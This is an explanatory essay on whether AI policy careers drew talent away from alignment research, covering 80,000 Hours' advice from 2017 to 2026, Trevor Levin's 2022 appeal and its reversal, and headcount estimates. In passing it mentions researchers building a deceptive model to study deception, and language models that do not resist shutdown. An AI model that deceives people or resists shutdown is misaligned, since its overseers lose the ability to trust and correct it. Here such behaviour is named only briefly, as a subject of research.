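# Did AI policy careers take talent away from alignment research?

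## What the worry claims and what would have to be true

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. AI governance and policy covers research, government work and advocacy on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. The two fields developed together in the 2010s, and many of the early workers in both feared that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Some people who share that fear also worry that career advisers, funders and the prestige of policy work led capable people into policy when very few were working on alignment. Others reply that the fields need different skills, or that policy work was scarcer than alignment work.

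The alleged effect is diversion, in which a person who would have done useful alignment research does policy work instead. Nobody can count such cases directly, because the alignment research never happened. The steps that would have to lead to diversion are easier to check, at least roughly.

### The two fields

"Alignment" can mean a property of an AI system or the work of producing that property. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for the property, a system's propensity to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses it for the work of creating or modifying AI so that it matches intended behaviour, goals and values. Alignment research is part of technical AI safety, which also includes evaluations, interpretability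 (the study of why a model does what it does), robustness and monitoring.

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a spectrum from empirical to theoretical work. Empirical researchers program and run experiments on existing models. They might build a model that deceives people to study how deception works, or test whether a model trained on one kind of input still behaves well on another. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that do not exist yet. They work out what properties a safe algorithm should have, then look for algorithms with those properties. Many spend much of their time proving theorems. The employers are AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, university groups, and a few nonprofits such as the Alignment Research Center.

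Policy work is more varied. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* lists six kinds: government jobs, policy research, industry jobs, advocacy and lobbying, outside auditing of AI systems, and international coordination. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, shows how policy research can become useful. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, CSET's staff started working on export controls, data protection and cybersecurity for AI in 2019, when most policymakers were not thinking about AI. When Congress later wanted to know whether hardware export controls would be useful, CSET's researchers were there to testify.

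Some jobs belong to both fields. Technical AI governance uses technical expertise to design, inform or enforce policy, and 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* gives a good example of why it's needed. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips above a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed to bring it under the threshold. Drafting a rule that prevents this takes someone who understands chips, and such a person might also have made a decent alignment researcher, which is much less likely of a lobbyist or a legislative aide. How many researchers policy could have cost alignment therefore depends a good deal on which of these people we count.

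### The advisers, the funder and the training programme

Much of the argument concerns effective altruism (EA) and a handful of organisations close to it. EA aims to do the most good with time and money. William MacAskill, who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes a community that uses "evidence and scientific reasoning" to work out how. He and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011. According to the EA Forum entry *80,000 Hours*, the organisation put great emphasis in its early years on earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate. From around 2015 it turned towards research, advocacy and policy.

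Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in this period. It dates its first support for the field to 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It compares causes by importance, tractability (how much further progress money can buy) and neglectedness, because a dollar achieves more where few others are giving. People in EA apply the same reasoning to careers, which makes joining a tiny field look very valuable.

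MATS pairs new researchers in alignment, security and governance with experienced mentors for 12 weeks. Before its summer 2026 round, MATS reported that 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors had taken part over four years.

### Why a few dozen people could seem to matter

Very few people worked full-time on technical AI safety at the end of 2016. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the website of the research group AI Impacts, counted seven research fellows on the largest team, at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Google DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had only just joined. More than 50 organisations had some explicit programme on AI safety, but together they spent perhaps $6.6 million that year.

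Two years later the field was still small. In *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*, a LessWrong question thread, one contributor counted 37 researchers with a safety focus in September 2018, in addition to those at MIRI, and another 38 who did safety work part-time. Another contributor guessed that 10,000 researchers were working to make AI more capable, and would have been surprised to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Ten more full-time safety researchers would have enlarged the group of 37 by about a quarter, so it was reasonable to worry if ten mathematically gifted graduates went to Washington instead.

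Policy was short of people too, though. In AI Impacts' figures, total spending on AI safety doubled in 2016, while budgets for AI strategy, the closest category to policy work, grew by about 20%. The only large strategy centre was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. According to the guest post, non-technical funding had fallen behind, probably because nobody had specified a route into that kind of work as clearly as the technical one. So people were already complaining by 2017 that policy got too little.

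### Five conditions

For the worry to be right, five things have to be true together.

| What has to be true | Cases that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Advice, money or prestige changed people's choices | 80,000 Hours' advice from 2017 to 2026; funders' grants |
| Those people could have done good alignment research | The skills each field uses; alignment researchers who moved into policy |
| Alignment could have employed and supervised them | What organisations could not hire, and where trainees went |
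| Policy work did not bring in as many new alignment researchers as it took | Headcounts of both fields; researchers' moves into government |
| A further alignment researcher was worth more than a further policy worker | The 2022 appeal for technical researchers and its author's reversal; hiring shortages in both fields |

Whether anybody's choice changed depends on what they would have done without the advice, the money or the prestige. 80,000 Hours reports that it had advised more than 7,500 people one-on-one by early 2026. More than 3,000 people have told it that they significantly changed their career plans because of it. Those numbers are large compared with a field of a few dozen people, so it is hard to argue that the advice had no effect. But the 3,000 include people in every career that 80,000 Hours discusses, and they are reporting on themselves. Someone who credits an adviser may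 already have been close to choosing a policy job. The effect of prestige is even harder to detect, since few people will say, or perhaps know, that they took a job because their friends admired it.

Whether people who went into AI policy could have done alignment research depends on personal fit, meaning how well a person is likely to do in one kind of work compared with their other options. General cleverness is a poor guide to this. In a post on "talent gaps", 80,000 Hours conceded that its use of the term had confused people, because fields usually lack specific skills rather than talent in general. Its list of what AI work then lacked included both machine learning researchers and people with the policy expertise to hold influential government posts. A person can be rare and valuable in one of these roles and useless in the other. As a rough test for research engineers, 80,000 Hours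 quoted Google DeepMind's safety team as saying it would probably want to interview anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared the team's interests. Many bright policy graduates could not do that, though some could.

Another factor is absorptive capacity, the number of newcomers a field can employ, supervise and train at a given time. An 80,000 Hours guide describes a strong need for skilled researchers but attributes the difficulty of getting jobs to a shortage of managers. A field can badly need researchers and still turn most applicants away, because a new researcher needs someone to suggest a problem and notice when the results are wrong, and a field of forty people has few who can do that. The post on talent gaps estimates that a typical hiring process accepts roughly 1% to 10% of applicants, so an organisation three times as keen to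 hire as the average would still reject at least 70%.

Policy work can also bring people into alignment research. A government that sets up an institute to test AI models needs researchers to staff it, and a student may first learn of the alignment problem from a congressional hearing. If enough people entered alignment in these ways, policy careers caused no net loss of talent.

### Counting the loss

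The first four conditions fit into a short formula:

**researchers lost = N × a × c × h − G**

N is the number of people who entered policy, and *a* is the share of them who would have chosen differently without the advice, money or prestige. *c* is the share of that group able to do alignment research, and *h* is the share of those able people who could have found a supervised post. G is the number of researchers alignment gained because policy work drew attention and money to the field.

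Each share applies only to the people left over from the step before, so *c* is the proportion of able researchers among people whom advice had swayed. That could be higher than the proportion among everyone in policy if advisers mostly talked to mathematicians and computer scientists, or lower if technically gifted people tended to ignore their advice.

Two made-up cases show the range. Both take 100 entrants to policy and set G at zero.

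- In the low case the shares are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Seventy of the hundred would have gone into policy anyway. Of the other 30, only 6 could have done alignment research, and 3 of those would have found a post. Alignment loses **3 people**.
- In the high case the shares are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. Sixty people changed course, 30 of them had the ability, and 24 would have found a post. Alignment loses **24 people**.

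None of these shares is an estimate of what happened. In a field of 300, roughly the number 80,000 Hours estimated for technical safety work in 2022, the losses come to 1% and 8%. No share in the high case is more than two and a half times its counterpart in the low one, yet the result is eight times as large because the differences multiply. Two people who disagree modestly about each step could therefore disagree widely about whether the loss matters. G can also offset the loss entirely. In the low case, three researchers whom policy work brought into alignment would cancel it, and a fourth would turn it into a gain.

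The formula is crude and could overstate or understate the loss. If someone who went into policy would otherwise have taken an alignment post, and the next applicant took it instead, the field lost no headcount, only the difference in ability between the two, which may be small. So *h* should cover only posts that would have stood empty, or that an employer would have created for the extra person. The formula could also understate early losses, because it treats a researcher missing in 2018 like one missing in 2022, when the first might have become a supervisor in those four years. Since the field lacked supervisors, an early loss could have kept out later newcomers as well.

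### What the loss bought

Even a firm figure for researchers lost would not settle whether the trade was bad, because policy gained workers. In the low case, 30 people changed course and alignment lost 3 researchers, so policy gained ten workers for each researcher lost. In the high case it gained 60 for 24, or two and a half for each. (With G at zero, the ratio is 1 divided by *c* × *h*.) If the people who would not have become researchers would otherwise have done little of value, the advice as a whole did harm only if one alignment researcher was worth more than ten policy workers in the low case, or two and a half in the high case. The case against the advisers and funders therefore needs a bigger gap in value than the case of a single person who would have become a good researcher, where it is enough that the research was worth more than the policy job.

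The size of the gap is a matter of judgement. Although *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* leaves policy research out of its scope, it holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them. If so, another researcher may produce a technique that developers don't use. But it also finds that current science does not adequately cover some severe risks, and a law cannot make companies adopt safeguards that have not been invented.

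No one can judge a policy worker's value from results either. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that much research on AI governance may prove useless. Even when a policy passes, it's usually hard to know whether particular research made the difference, or whether the policy did any good. Technical researchers also disagree strongly about which approaches to safety will work. With so little to measure, an informed person's view can change quickly. Trevor Levin wrote *Even more early-career EAs should try AI safety technical research*, but withdrew its conclusion in May 2023, mainly because policy had come to look more tractable and alignment less so.

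## A 2022 appeal for more technical researchers, and its author's reversal

Levin posted *Even more early-career EAs should try AI safety technical research* on the EA Forum on 30 June 2022, addressing people in effective altruism who were just starting their careers. A large and growing share of them agreed that AI was the most important problem, many were good at mathematics, and 80,000 Hours had recommended technical research for years. He was puzzled that many who seemed capable of it weren't planning to do it and had never seriously tried. He estimated that 100 to 200 people were doing such research full-time, and expected the number to stay below 1,000 for at least a few more years.

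Levin, who was not an alignment researcher, was working that summer at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and told a commenter that he still planned a career in governance. In a footnote, he conceded that his reasons for going into policy (it interested him, he wrote and talked well, and he was a US citizen) had not been good enough to justify skipping a trial of technical work. By his own standard, he might be someone whom policy diverted from alignment research, though neither he nor anyone else knows whether he would have been good at research.

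### Why try research first

Levin argued that people can't tell whether they would be very good at something until they try it, and that those who do well in policy or philosophy tend to be good thinkers in general, so they have some chance of contributing to technical research. Because careers also differ enormously in how much good they do, he thought people should start with whatever would do the most good if they turned out to be excellent at it, and work down from there. He put technical safety research first because AI could become very powerful and few people were trying to make it do what we want. He granted that policy work could matter a great deal, but thought its impact was "predicated on the technical researchers, at some point, solving the problems".

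He was about 90% confident that more people in effective altruism should plan on technical research, but only about 70% confident that more than half of those early in their careers should try it. He was less sure of the second claim because researchers disagreed about who could be useful. Some thought that alignment needed a handful of people on the level of John von Neumann, and that the merely brilliant would get in the way and should work on something like governance instead. Others, including people at Redwood Research and Anthropic, seemed to think that the merely brilliant could do valuable engineering and interpretability work. If the first group was right, hardly anyone who went into policy could have done useful alignment research, so policy careers took little talent away from it.

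Levin suggested a trial of a few months, spent taking an AI course, working through a reading programme or writing summaries of existing research. Anyone who found this miserable could stop. But he also estimated that delaying a policy career by a year would reduce its lifetime impact by 10–20%, assuming that powerful AI was about twenty years away and that a person would get four promotions in that time, each roughly tripling their influence. Benjamin Todd replied that Levin was treating a guess about the date as a certainty. Todd instead assumed a 5% chance each year that AI would arrive and make all later work moot, with a person's productivity growing by 30% a year up to a ceiling. On those assumptions, a year's delay reduced lifetime impact by 6.6%.

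At Todd's rate, three months would cost a little under 2%. Let *p* be the chance that the trial reveals a real talent for research, and let *k* be how many times more good that person would then do in research than in policy. The trial is worth it, roughly, when

**p × (k − 1) > the cost of the trial**

If research would do ten times as much good as policy, a chance of about 1 in 500 is enough to justify the trial. If it would do twice as much, the chance has to be about 1 in 60, and at 1.1 times it has to be about 1 in 6. Levin's upper figure of 20% a year triples all of these chances. If research would do no more good than policy, then by this calculation no chance is high enough. So whether Levin was right to rank research first matters much more than how little is lost by trying it.

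### Status and prestige

Levin thought people avoided research mostly because of how they saw themselves. Those who did technical work were unusually visible within effective altruism, so others overestimated how many there were. At a conference in Boston, 89 of about 970 attendees listed technical safety research as an area of expertise. Levin checked the first five alphabetically and found four undergraduates and one PhD student. A newcomer surrounded by such people would conclude that they were far cleverer, when some had only picked up a vocabulary that takes a couple of weeks to learn. The newcomer could keep up in conversations about policy and philosophy, so chose one of those fields instead. Levin considered this part of a wider pattern in which high-achieving students respond strongly to status and choose careers for reasons of identity and emotion.

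In Levin's account, alignment research has higher standing than policy, which puts people off. This is nearly the reverse of the claim that the prestige of policy drew people in. If Levin is right, alignment loses able people who underrate themselves, and some encouragement might bring them back. Encouragement would do little if alignment is instead losing ambitious people to the prestige of Washington.

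Most of the evidence on status comes from inside effective altruism and AI safety, and it favours Levin. Kerry Vaughan, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote in 2018 that one of a few ways to be "cool in EA" was to have philosophical or technical skills. In the same comment, reproduced in *Don't optimise for social status within the EA community*, Vaughan complained that this drew people away from the work they were best suited to. Another way to be cool was to work on whatever was new and fashionable, which at times may have included AI policy. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French think tank CeSIA, complained that research was high-status while the work that moves policy went unrewarded. This is weak evidence on whether alignment researchers outrank policy researchers, because Segerie has an interest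 in saying so, as he admits, and was mainly comparing advocates with governance researchers.

Outside these circles the ranking may well have been different. A policy worker posting as Locke_USA replied to Levin, warning that a few months of studying alignment could harm a policy career if it left a strange gap on a CV or a link to "a weird-looking organization". A student who cared what ordinary employers thought had some reason to prefer a congressional office to a small alignment nonprofit. But this is an inference from one remark, and Levin doesn't mention prestige as a reason for choosing policy.

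There is even less evidence on pay and selectivity. AI companies generally pay researchers far more than Congress pays its staff, so money is unlikely to have drawn many people from laboratory research to Washington, although it might have drawn some away from poorly funded alignment nonprofits. A commenter on Levin's post had heard that more than 800 people applied for 40 places on a machine learning course run by Redwood Research, which would mean about 5% got in. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, Segerie put the number of governance places at MATS at about ten per cohort. Neither figure shows which kind of job people admired more, or which they would have chosen if both had accepted them. No like-for-like comparison of Washington fellowships and laboratory research jobs seems to exist, so the claim that prestige pulled people into policy rests mostly on impressions.

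### The reply from policy

Locke_USA, who had worked in policy for more than three years, disagreed that alignment was the neglected field. Locke guessed that only about 25 people were doing relevant, high-quality work on AI policy, not counting the more academic work on AI strategy. Locke wasn't confident in that figure, but would have been very sceptical of any list with more than 75 names. Someone who could do either job might therefore do more good as the 25th person in applied policy than as the 200th in technical research.

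Levin's post offers a way to check this. He wrote that adding 0.01% to the work done on alignment beats adding 0.1% to the work done on policy if alignment is more than ten times as valuable. By Locke's numbers, an average newcomer adds 0.5% to alignment (one part in 200) or 4% to policy (one part in 25). Alignment as a whole would then have to be more than eight times as valuable as policy for that newcomer to do more good in alignment. With 75 people in policy, it would only have to be about three times as valuable. This calculation treats everyone as equally able, which nobody in the discussion believed, but it shows how much Levin's case relied on alignment being the smaller field.

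Other commenters thought he had undercounted alignment as well. One of them, Gavin, had counted 300 people two years earlier and guessed that the full-time equivalent was now about 350, which would raise the ratio of alignment to policy people from eight to fourteen. Levin checked the older list and found it badly inflated. For instance, it listed 41 people at a Berkeley research centre with a total staff of 24. Owen Cotton-Barratt added that about half the people on the list worked on strategy and policy. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research also thought the numbers were much too high. Levin's range still looked fairly sound after these objections, but even at his lower figure of 100, alignment had four times as many people as Locke counted in policy.

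Locke's other practical objection was that technical study takes time from learning policy. Levin had advised most policy professionals to build a fairly deep familiarity with alignment research. Locke thought that perhaps a quarter of them should spend significant time on it, and could not remember a situation where the ability to tell useful safety research from useless research would have helped much. In such a situation, Locke argued, it would be quicker to ask three to five trusted people. Locke also thought that formal credentials, such as a graduate degree in computer science, could help a policy career, but that three months of private study would not.

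Within days, Levin had changed "fairly deep" familiarity to "basic" and was urging only "the plurality" of early-career people, rather than "most", to try technical research. He agreed that people aiming for applied policy or government should rarely spend months training in alignment, and added that he didn't want to convince the next great policy researcher that they were useless. But he still thought that policy was very unlikely to stop advanced AI for good, and that success would therefore ultimately depend on somebody solving the alignment problem.

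Locke answered that a solution also has to be adopted. Some nuclear weapons safety measures were not used until decades after their invention. One could therefore reverse Levin's argument and say that success ultimately depends on having thoughtful people in government.

Both points can be true, but neither settles where people should work. In a simple model, the chance of success is *t* × *g*, where *t* is the chance that researchers find a technical solution in time and *g* is the chance that everyone who could build dangerous AI then uses that solution. Raising *t* by one percentage point adds *g* percentage points to the chance of success, and raising *g* by one point adds *t* points. If both are 50%, either increase adds half a point. Alignment work is the better choice if *g* is already close to 1, or if one more researcher can raise *t* much more than one more policy worker can raise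 *g*.

Levin had heard the argument that *g* was close to 1 from a speaker at an event for people interested in policy, whom he described only as a policy-sceptical "MIRI-type". The speaker said that the leading companies wanted to build safe AI and would adopt a solution if researchers could prove that it worked. Locke thought this might be right but found it naive to bet everything on it, because a government might seize the technology during an international crisis, or a company might skip a safety measure that slowed it down or distrust an outsider's solution. Another commenter, Jay Bailey, pointed out that persuading the first developer of advanced AI to use a solution was a different problem from making sure that nobody ever built such a system without one. Levin replied on 4 July 2022, four days after publishing his appeal, that he had probably been "over-anchoring" on the sceptic's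 model.

### The reversal

On 27 May 2023 Levin added a note withdrawing the conclusion. He now thought most people early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance through research, policy work or advocacy, except those with "outlier alignment research talent" or a very strong fit for something else.

He still thought people should pick the most important thing, and rule it out only if they had good reason to think that differences in personal fit outweighed the large differences in importance. But he had changed his mind about how tractable the two fields were. In terms of the small model, he now thought that one more person could move *g* further than he had supposed, and *t* less far. He gave no evidence for either judgement. The note came six months after the release of ChatGPT, when politicians had started to pay much more attention to AI, which may partly explain the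 change.

In July 2023 a commenter, CEvans, asked Levin whether the reversal should worry him. Levin had called for a large shift of people in one direction and changed his mind within a year, and such uncertainty is usually a reason to spread people across several fields. Levin didn't think he should change his views much. He said that following his original advice would have been a better use of time than basically anything except governance work, even for people who later went into governance.

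That is a fair defence of a trial lasting a few months, but a weaker one of using the method to direct a whole generation of graduates, because a modest change of opinion about tractability reverses the advice for most of them. Someone who started a doctorate in machine learning because of the 2022 post would still have had years left when the advice changed. The reversal also makes it harder to blame the people who chose policy in the meantime, since in Levin's later view most of them, including Levin, had chosen well.

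### Who voiced the worry

Between 2016 and 2022, few named alignment researchers explicitly said that policy was taking their people. Researchers did say that their field was tiny, as Shlegeris did in the argument over Levin's numbers, but a field can be tiny without policy having taken anyone from it. The "MIRI-type" speaker comes a little closer, and Locke had also met MIRI staff who were sceptical of policy. People who think policy work achieves little would presumably regret losing a good researcher to it. But these are second-hand reports of unnamed people, and they describe only doubt about policy's usefulness.

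Levin's post surprised one commenter, who had recently read complaints from others in the movement that too many people were going into AI safety and that other useful skills might run short. Another commenter, Linch, thought all such complaints arose because so few people in effective altruism worked on risks to the long-term future that nearly every problem would look understaffed.

That November, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez openly called for some alignment researchers to leave their field, and the reaction is better evidence of what people feared. They estimated that about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on the alignment problem, and proposed cutting this to about 50%. The rest would work on "buying time", which meant persuading AI companies to slow down, building tests that would reveal dangerous models, and writing papers that made the risks concrete. This work overlaps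 with policy but isn't the same, and the three admitted that they knew little about work involving governments.

Their main argument was that alignment researchers differ enormously in how much they contribute, and they found it plausible that the best contributed more than 50 to 100 times as much as the median. A median researcher who gave the whole field more time would also give the best researchers more time, and a rough calculation suggested that an hour spent this way gained between 1.5 and 5 hours of research. If they were right about how much researchers differ, the number who moved to policy is a poor measure of what alignment lost, because losing one of the best would do much more harm than losing ten median researchers. Larsen and colleagues also said that many people had been pushed into technical alignment and still had no promising ideas after years of trying, so some of the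 pressure on careers was towards alignment.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the world would get a lot worse if more people followed this advice. Although the proposal would move researchers out of alignment, his objection was mainly about the harm that advocacy might do, and only slightly about lost research. He thought advocacy would tempt people to exaggerate or lie for political influence, and that telling the world how powerful AI could become might make more people want to build it. He thought young people especially should not spend their first few years persuading others. Yet buying time was also among his top candidates for what to do himself.

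Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known complaint that too few people worked on alignment in 2023. He thought that plausibly 100,000 people worldwide did machine learning research, while about 300 worked on alignment. OpenAI's team for aligning systems more capable than people had about seven members, in a company of roughly 400. He was just as unhappy with the quality of the work, much of which he considered too abstract or only vaguely relevant, and he wanted excellent machine learning researchers to take over the problem. His complaint had little to do with policy, and he was even enthusiastic about one group's tests of dangerous capabilities, which he classed as governance because they bought time. In his account, the people who could have been doing alignment research were working on making AI more capable. Moving 1% of the 100,000 to alignment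 would have more than quadrupled the number of people in the field, which the few dozen people in AI policy were too few to do.

### Complaints that policy got too few

From 2024 on, people who complained publicly often wanted more governance work. In *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* (2024), the forum user sammyboiz argued that alignment research often makes AI more capable as a by-product, that outsiders lack access to the most advanced models, and that companies racing each other might ignore whatever safeguards a researcher finds. Sammyboiz begins by setting aside the possibility that people in effective altruism are better suited to technical work, which may be the best reason for many of them to do it.

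The replies turned to how hard alignment is. One commenter thought it had proved harder than expected, which made it urgent to gain time through government. Another thought it had proved easier, because the language models of the day generally did what people asked and didn't resist being shut down. A third pointed out that both views favoured governance, and the second commenter agreed, though he thought they called for different kinds of governance work. The point has some merit, because if alignment is easy, the existing researchers may be enough, and if it's close to impossible, a few more won't help. An extra researcher helps most when the problem is hard but solvable, and by May 2023 Levin had become less confident that alignment fit that description.

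*Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* (2025) asked why LessWrong discussed the subject so little. It noted that MIRI, which had the largest alignment team in 2016, had turned to informing policymakers and the public. It also cited the campaign group Control AI, which wrote to British parliamentarians without existing contacts, obtained 60 meetings and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. This is at least some evidence that policy had become more tractable, although signing a statement falls far short of passing a law.

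Complaints of this kind can depend on how governance is defined. In the discussion under the post, one reader classed 34% of recent AI submissions as clearly relevant to governance and another 12% as possibly relevant. One of the post's writers, judging the same list by titles alone, found 12–15%, so they disagreed almost entirely about what counted as governance. Segerie, who wanted more people in policy, gave a different explanation for the shortage: very few technical people were willing to reconsider their careers, or they didn't know how to, and there was little advanced training for those who did. If so, policy's supporters were having trouble attracting alignment researchers even when they asked for them.

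Segerie's 2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, is the most detailed of these complaints. He estimated that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He cited a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders ranked advocacy, policy and governance first among their priorities. He also quoted Shlegeris, who had once expected that solving misalignment would require deep new insights, but now thought that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the problem. Shlegeris had also become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures AI companies would have time for or be willing to adopt. These views bring Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, much closer to Locke's side of the argument.

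Segerie wanted mostly advocates. He cites a figure of about 3.6 governance researchers for every advocate in the United States, and he thought another hour of persuasion would do more good than another hour of research. Advocacy takes patience with officials and a willingness to repeat the same argument for months, which few people would look for in an alignment researcher. Policy organizations could hire many more advocates without taking anyone needed for alignment research.

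## What 80,000 Hours advised, 2017–2026

When Levin published his appeal in 2022, 80,000 Hours had been recommending AI policy careers for five years, alongside careers in technical research. It published Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* in June 2017. Brundage was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who had come to AI from energy policy in Washington. He wrote that technical safety research had grown dramatically in the past few years, and that policy was "just as important" and had become relatively more neglected. He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later. Much of the rest was about topics such as driverless cars and drones.

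Brundage wrote for people from many backgrounds, including law, economics, political science, philosophy and national security. He suggested undergraduates consider combining computer science with political science, public policy or economics. But he was most enthusiastic about people with a strong technical background in AI. He called a move from AI into policy "a particularly exciting career trajectory", because few such people worked in policy, and they might influence AI more there than through "discrete technical projects".

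That passage supports the worry about as well as anything in the early advice, since it told readers who could have done alignment research that policy might be a better use of their skills. But it was addressed to AI researchers in general. Most of them were making AI more capable, and alignment research lost nothing when one of those researchers moved into policy. At least some alignment researchers knew about the advice, because Jan Leike and David Krueger, who both worked on technical safety, gave feedback on earlier versions. Brundage noted that his reviewers didn't necessarily agree with him.

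In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, a podcast interview that month, Wiblin (2017) told Brundage that he sometimes met people who wanted to work on policy because they didn't feel cut out for technical research, and asked whether that was sensible. Brundage answered that policy was neither harder nor easier, "just different", and that it made sense to choose according to one's background. If these people had judged themselves correctly, alignment lost nothing when they chose policy, but if Levin was right that able people often underrate themselves, it lost a few who might have been good. Levin later advised such people to test their ability first, which Brundage didn't suggest in his answer.

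AI policy had few jobs in 2017. Wiblin said he quite often met very smart people who wanted to work in the field but could find hardly any groups that were hiring. Brundage compared this with technical AI safety about three years earlier, when people had wondered whether there would be any jobs at all. He thought the uncertainty had deterred some graduate students, so it is another explanation for why some people didn't become alignment researchers. A student who gave up on alignment in 2014 for lack of jobs was unlikely to choose policy instead, since it had even fewer.

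### Room for hundreds of people

80,000 Hours made a more specific case in *Working in US AI policy* (2019), after talking to federal officials, congressional staffers and scientists at AI companies. Its summary on the EA Forum was aimed at thoughtful Americans, particularly those who had attended or could get into a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. Few law students would have become alignment researchers, but alignment was short of people who could get into a top machine learning programme, and 80,000 Hours was telling them that US policy might be one of their best options.

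80,000 Hours thought there was room for hundreds of people in AI policy. It explained this number in a version of its advice revised in July 2023. It wanted at least 20 senior people in government who understood advanced AI, and if a typical entrant had a 10% chance of reaching a senior position, about 200 people would have to start. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that thinking about ideal numbers in this way "ignores opportunity cost", meaning whatever else those 200 people could have done.

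The loss to alignment could have been large. If, for illustration, a tenth of the 200 would otherwise have become alignment researchers, the field would have lost 20 people, when the September 2018 count included only 37 full-time researchers outside MIRI. But 200 was a goal, and people would have entered policy work over many years, while alignment was growing too.

In the same article, 80,000 Hours said it expected the median person in US AI policy to have little impact, because success required being in the right office at the right time with the right expertise, and the problem had to be solvable but not solve itself. It recommended the career for the small chance of a very large effect. It also preferred a policy job at a leading AI company to a similarly senior one in Washington, partly because the companies were likely to matter more in the near term.

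A shorter profile made the general case for AI policy to readers of any nationality. Todd (2021) introduced it to the EA Forum in November 2021 in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*. According to the profile, policy was as important as technical work and more neglected, with only a handful of people taking a long-term perspective, compared with perhaps 20 to 50 full-time technical safety researchers. That range looks too low for 2021. Levin guessed 100 to 200 seven months later, and 80,000 Hours later put the figure for 2022 at about 300. A higher figure would have made policy look even more neglected.

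The profile separated two kinds of policy work. Government jobs suited people with well-rounded skills who could maintain relationships and put up with a slow bureaucracy, and there might be room for hundreds of them. Research jobs suited people who could get into a top-ten graduate school in a relevant subject. Until shortly before then, it had been very hard to become a policy researcher without quickly becoming one of the best 30 or so people in the field. The profile gave no specific advice to mathematicians, and a separate review covered technical research. But one of the profile's two model careers was Ben Garfinkel's, and he had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale before becoming a governance researcher. The people most likely to have been useful to alignment were probably competing for the few research posts rather than the hundreds of possible government jobs, which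 called for other strengths.

### What leaders thought was missing

While developing this advice, 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders in effective altruism in August 2017 and June 2018, mostly at a meeting of leaders in Oakland, California. Both surveys asked which skills the respondent's own organisation and the community as a whole needed. The numbers below are how many people named each skill.

| Skill | Community, 2017 | Community, 2018 | Own organisation, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 |
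|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and policy experts | 23 | 23 | 6 | 7 |
| Machine learning or AI technical expertise | 14 | 19 | 9 | 11 |

In both years, policy expertise was the skill that most leaders thought the community lacked. Yet more of them wanted technical AI expertise than policy expertise in their own organisations.

The 38 respondents to *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) included five from Open Philanthropy, three each from 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, and two each from the alignment nonprofit MIRI and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Others worked on animal welfare or global health. For *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 80,000 Hours surveyed 37 people, including one each from MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley's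 Center for Human-Compatible AI. It classed only ten of the 37 as working on the long-term future. Most of the others were building the effective altruism movement, studying its priorities, or working on something else.

So most of these leaders had no particular knowledge of what alignment research needed. 80,000 Hours also didn't ask them about AI policy specifically, so a "policy expert" could have been someone who worked on pandemics or farm animals. It said it wasn't clear whether respondents wanted such people in government, in other policy organisations or in new ones. In 2018 each respondent could choose up to six skills, so they could choose both policy and machine learning. The rise from 14 to 19 for technical expertise may be partly due to the three AI research organisations that joined the sample that year.

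Leaders' answers about their own organisations are more reliable in one way, because people usually know whom they are trying to hire. But few of these organisations did any policy work, and a charity evaluator, for example, doesn't need a congressional expert. If policy had hardly any employers in 2018, a survey of existing employers would miss most of the need for policy work. Leaders' answers about the whole community could reflect that need, but only as an impression, and 80,000 Hours warned that many people had probably answered quickly and intuitively. On one of the trickier questions in 2017, many gave the inverse of the number they meant.

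In April 2019 80,000 Hours added a notice to both surveys that linked to its post on "talent gaps" and repeated the point about specific skills, but it didn't withdraw any of the figures. The post also said that a shortage may be evidence that most people can't easily help, because jobs are hard to fill when they need a rare combination of skills. 80,000 Hours had also seen some jobs that were once hard to fill attract so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell which were best. A mathematician who chose policy in 2017 because leaders said it was short of people would therefore have read too much into the survey, and so would a lawyer who retrained in machine learning because 14 leaders had asked for more of it.

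### Policy moves to first place

80,000 Hours ranked technical safety research first on its list of career paths, and AI governance and policy second, until August 2024, when it swapped the two. Levin had made the same switch fifteen months earlier.

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* gives several reasons for the change. The number of policy roles was growing especially fast, governments seemed more ready to act than they had a few years before, and policy jobs inside AI companies had turned out to matter. AI policy was still less developed as a field than technical research. Industry was also pushing back against attempts to regulate AI, so more people might be needed to argue for sensible rules.

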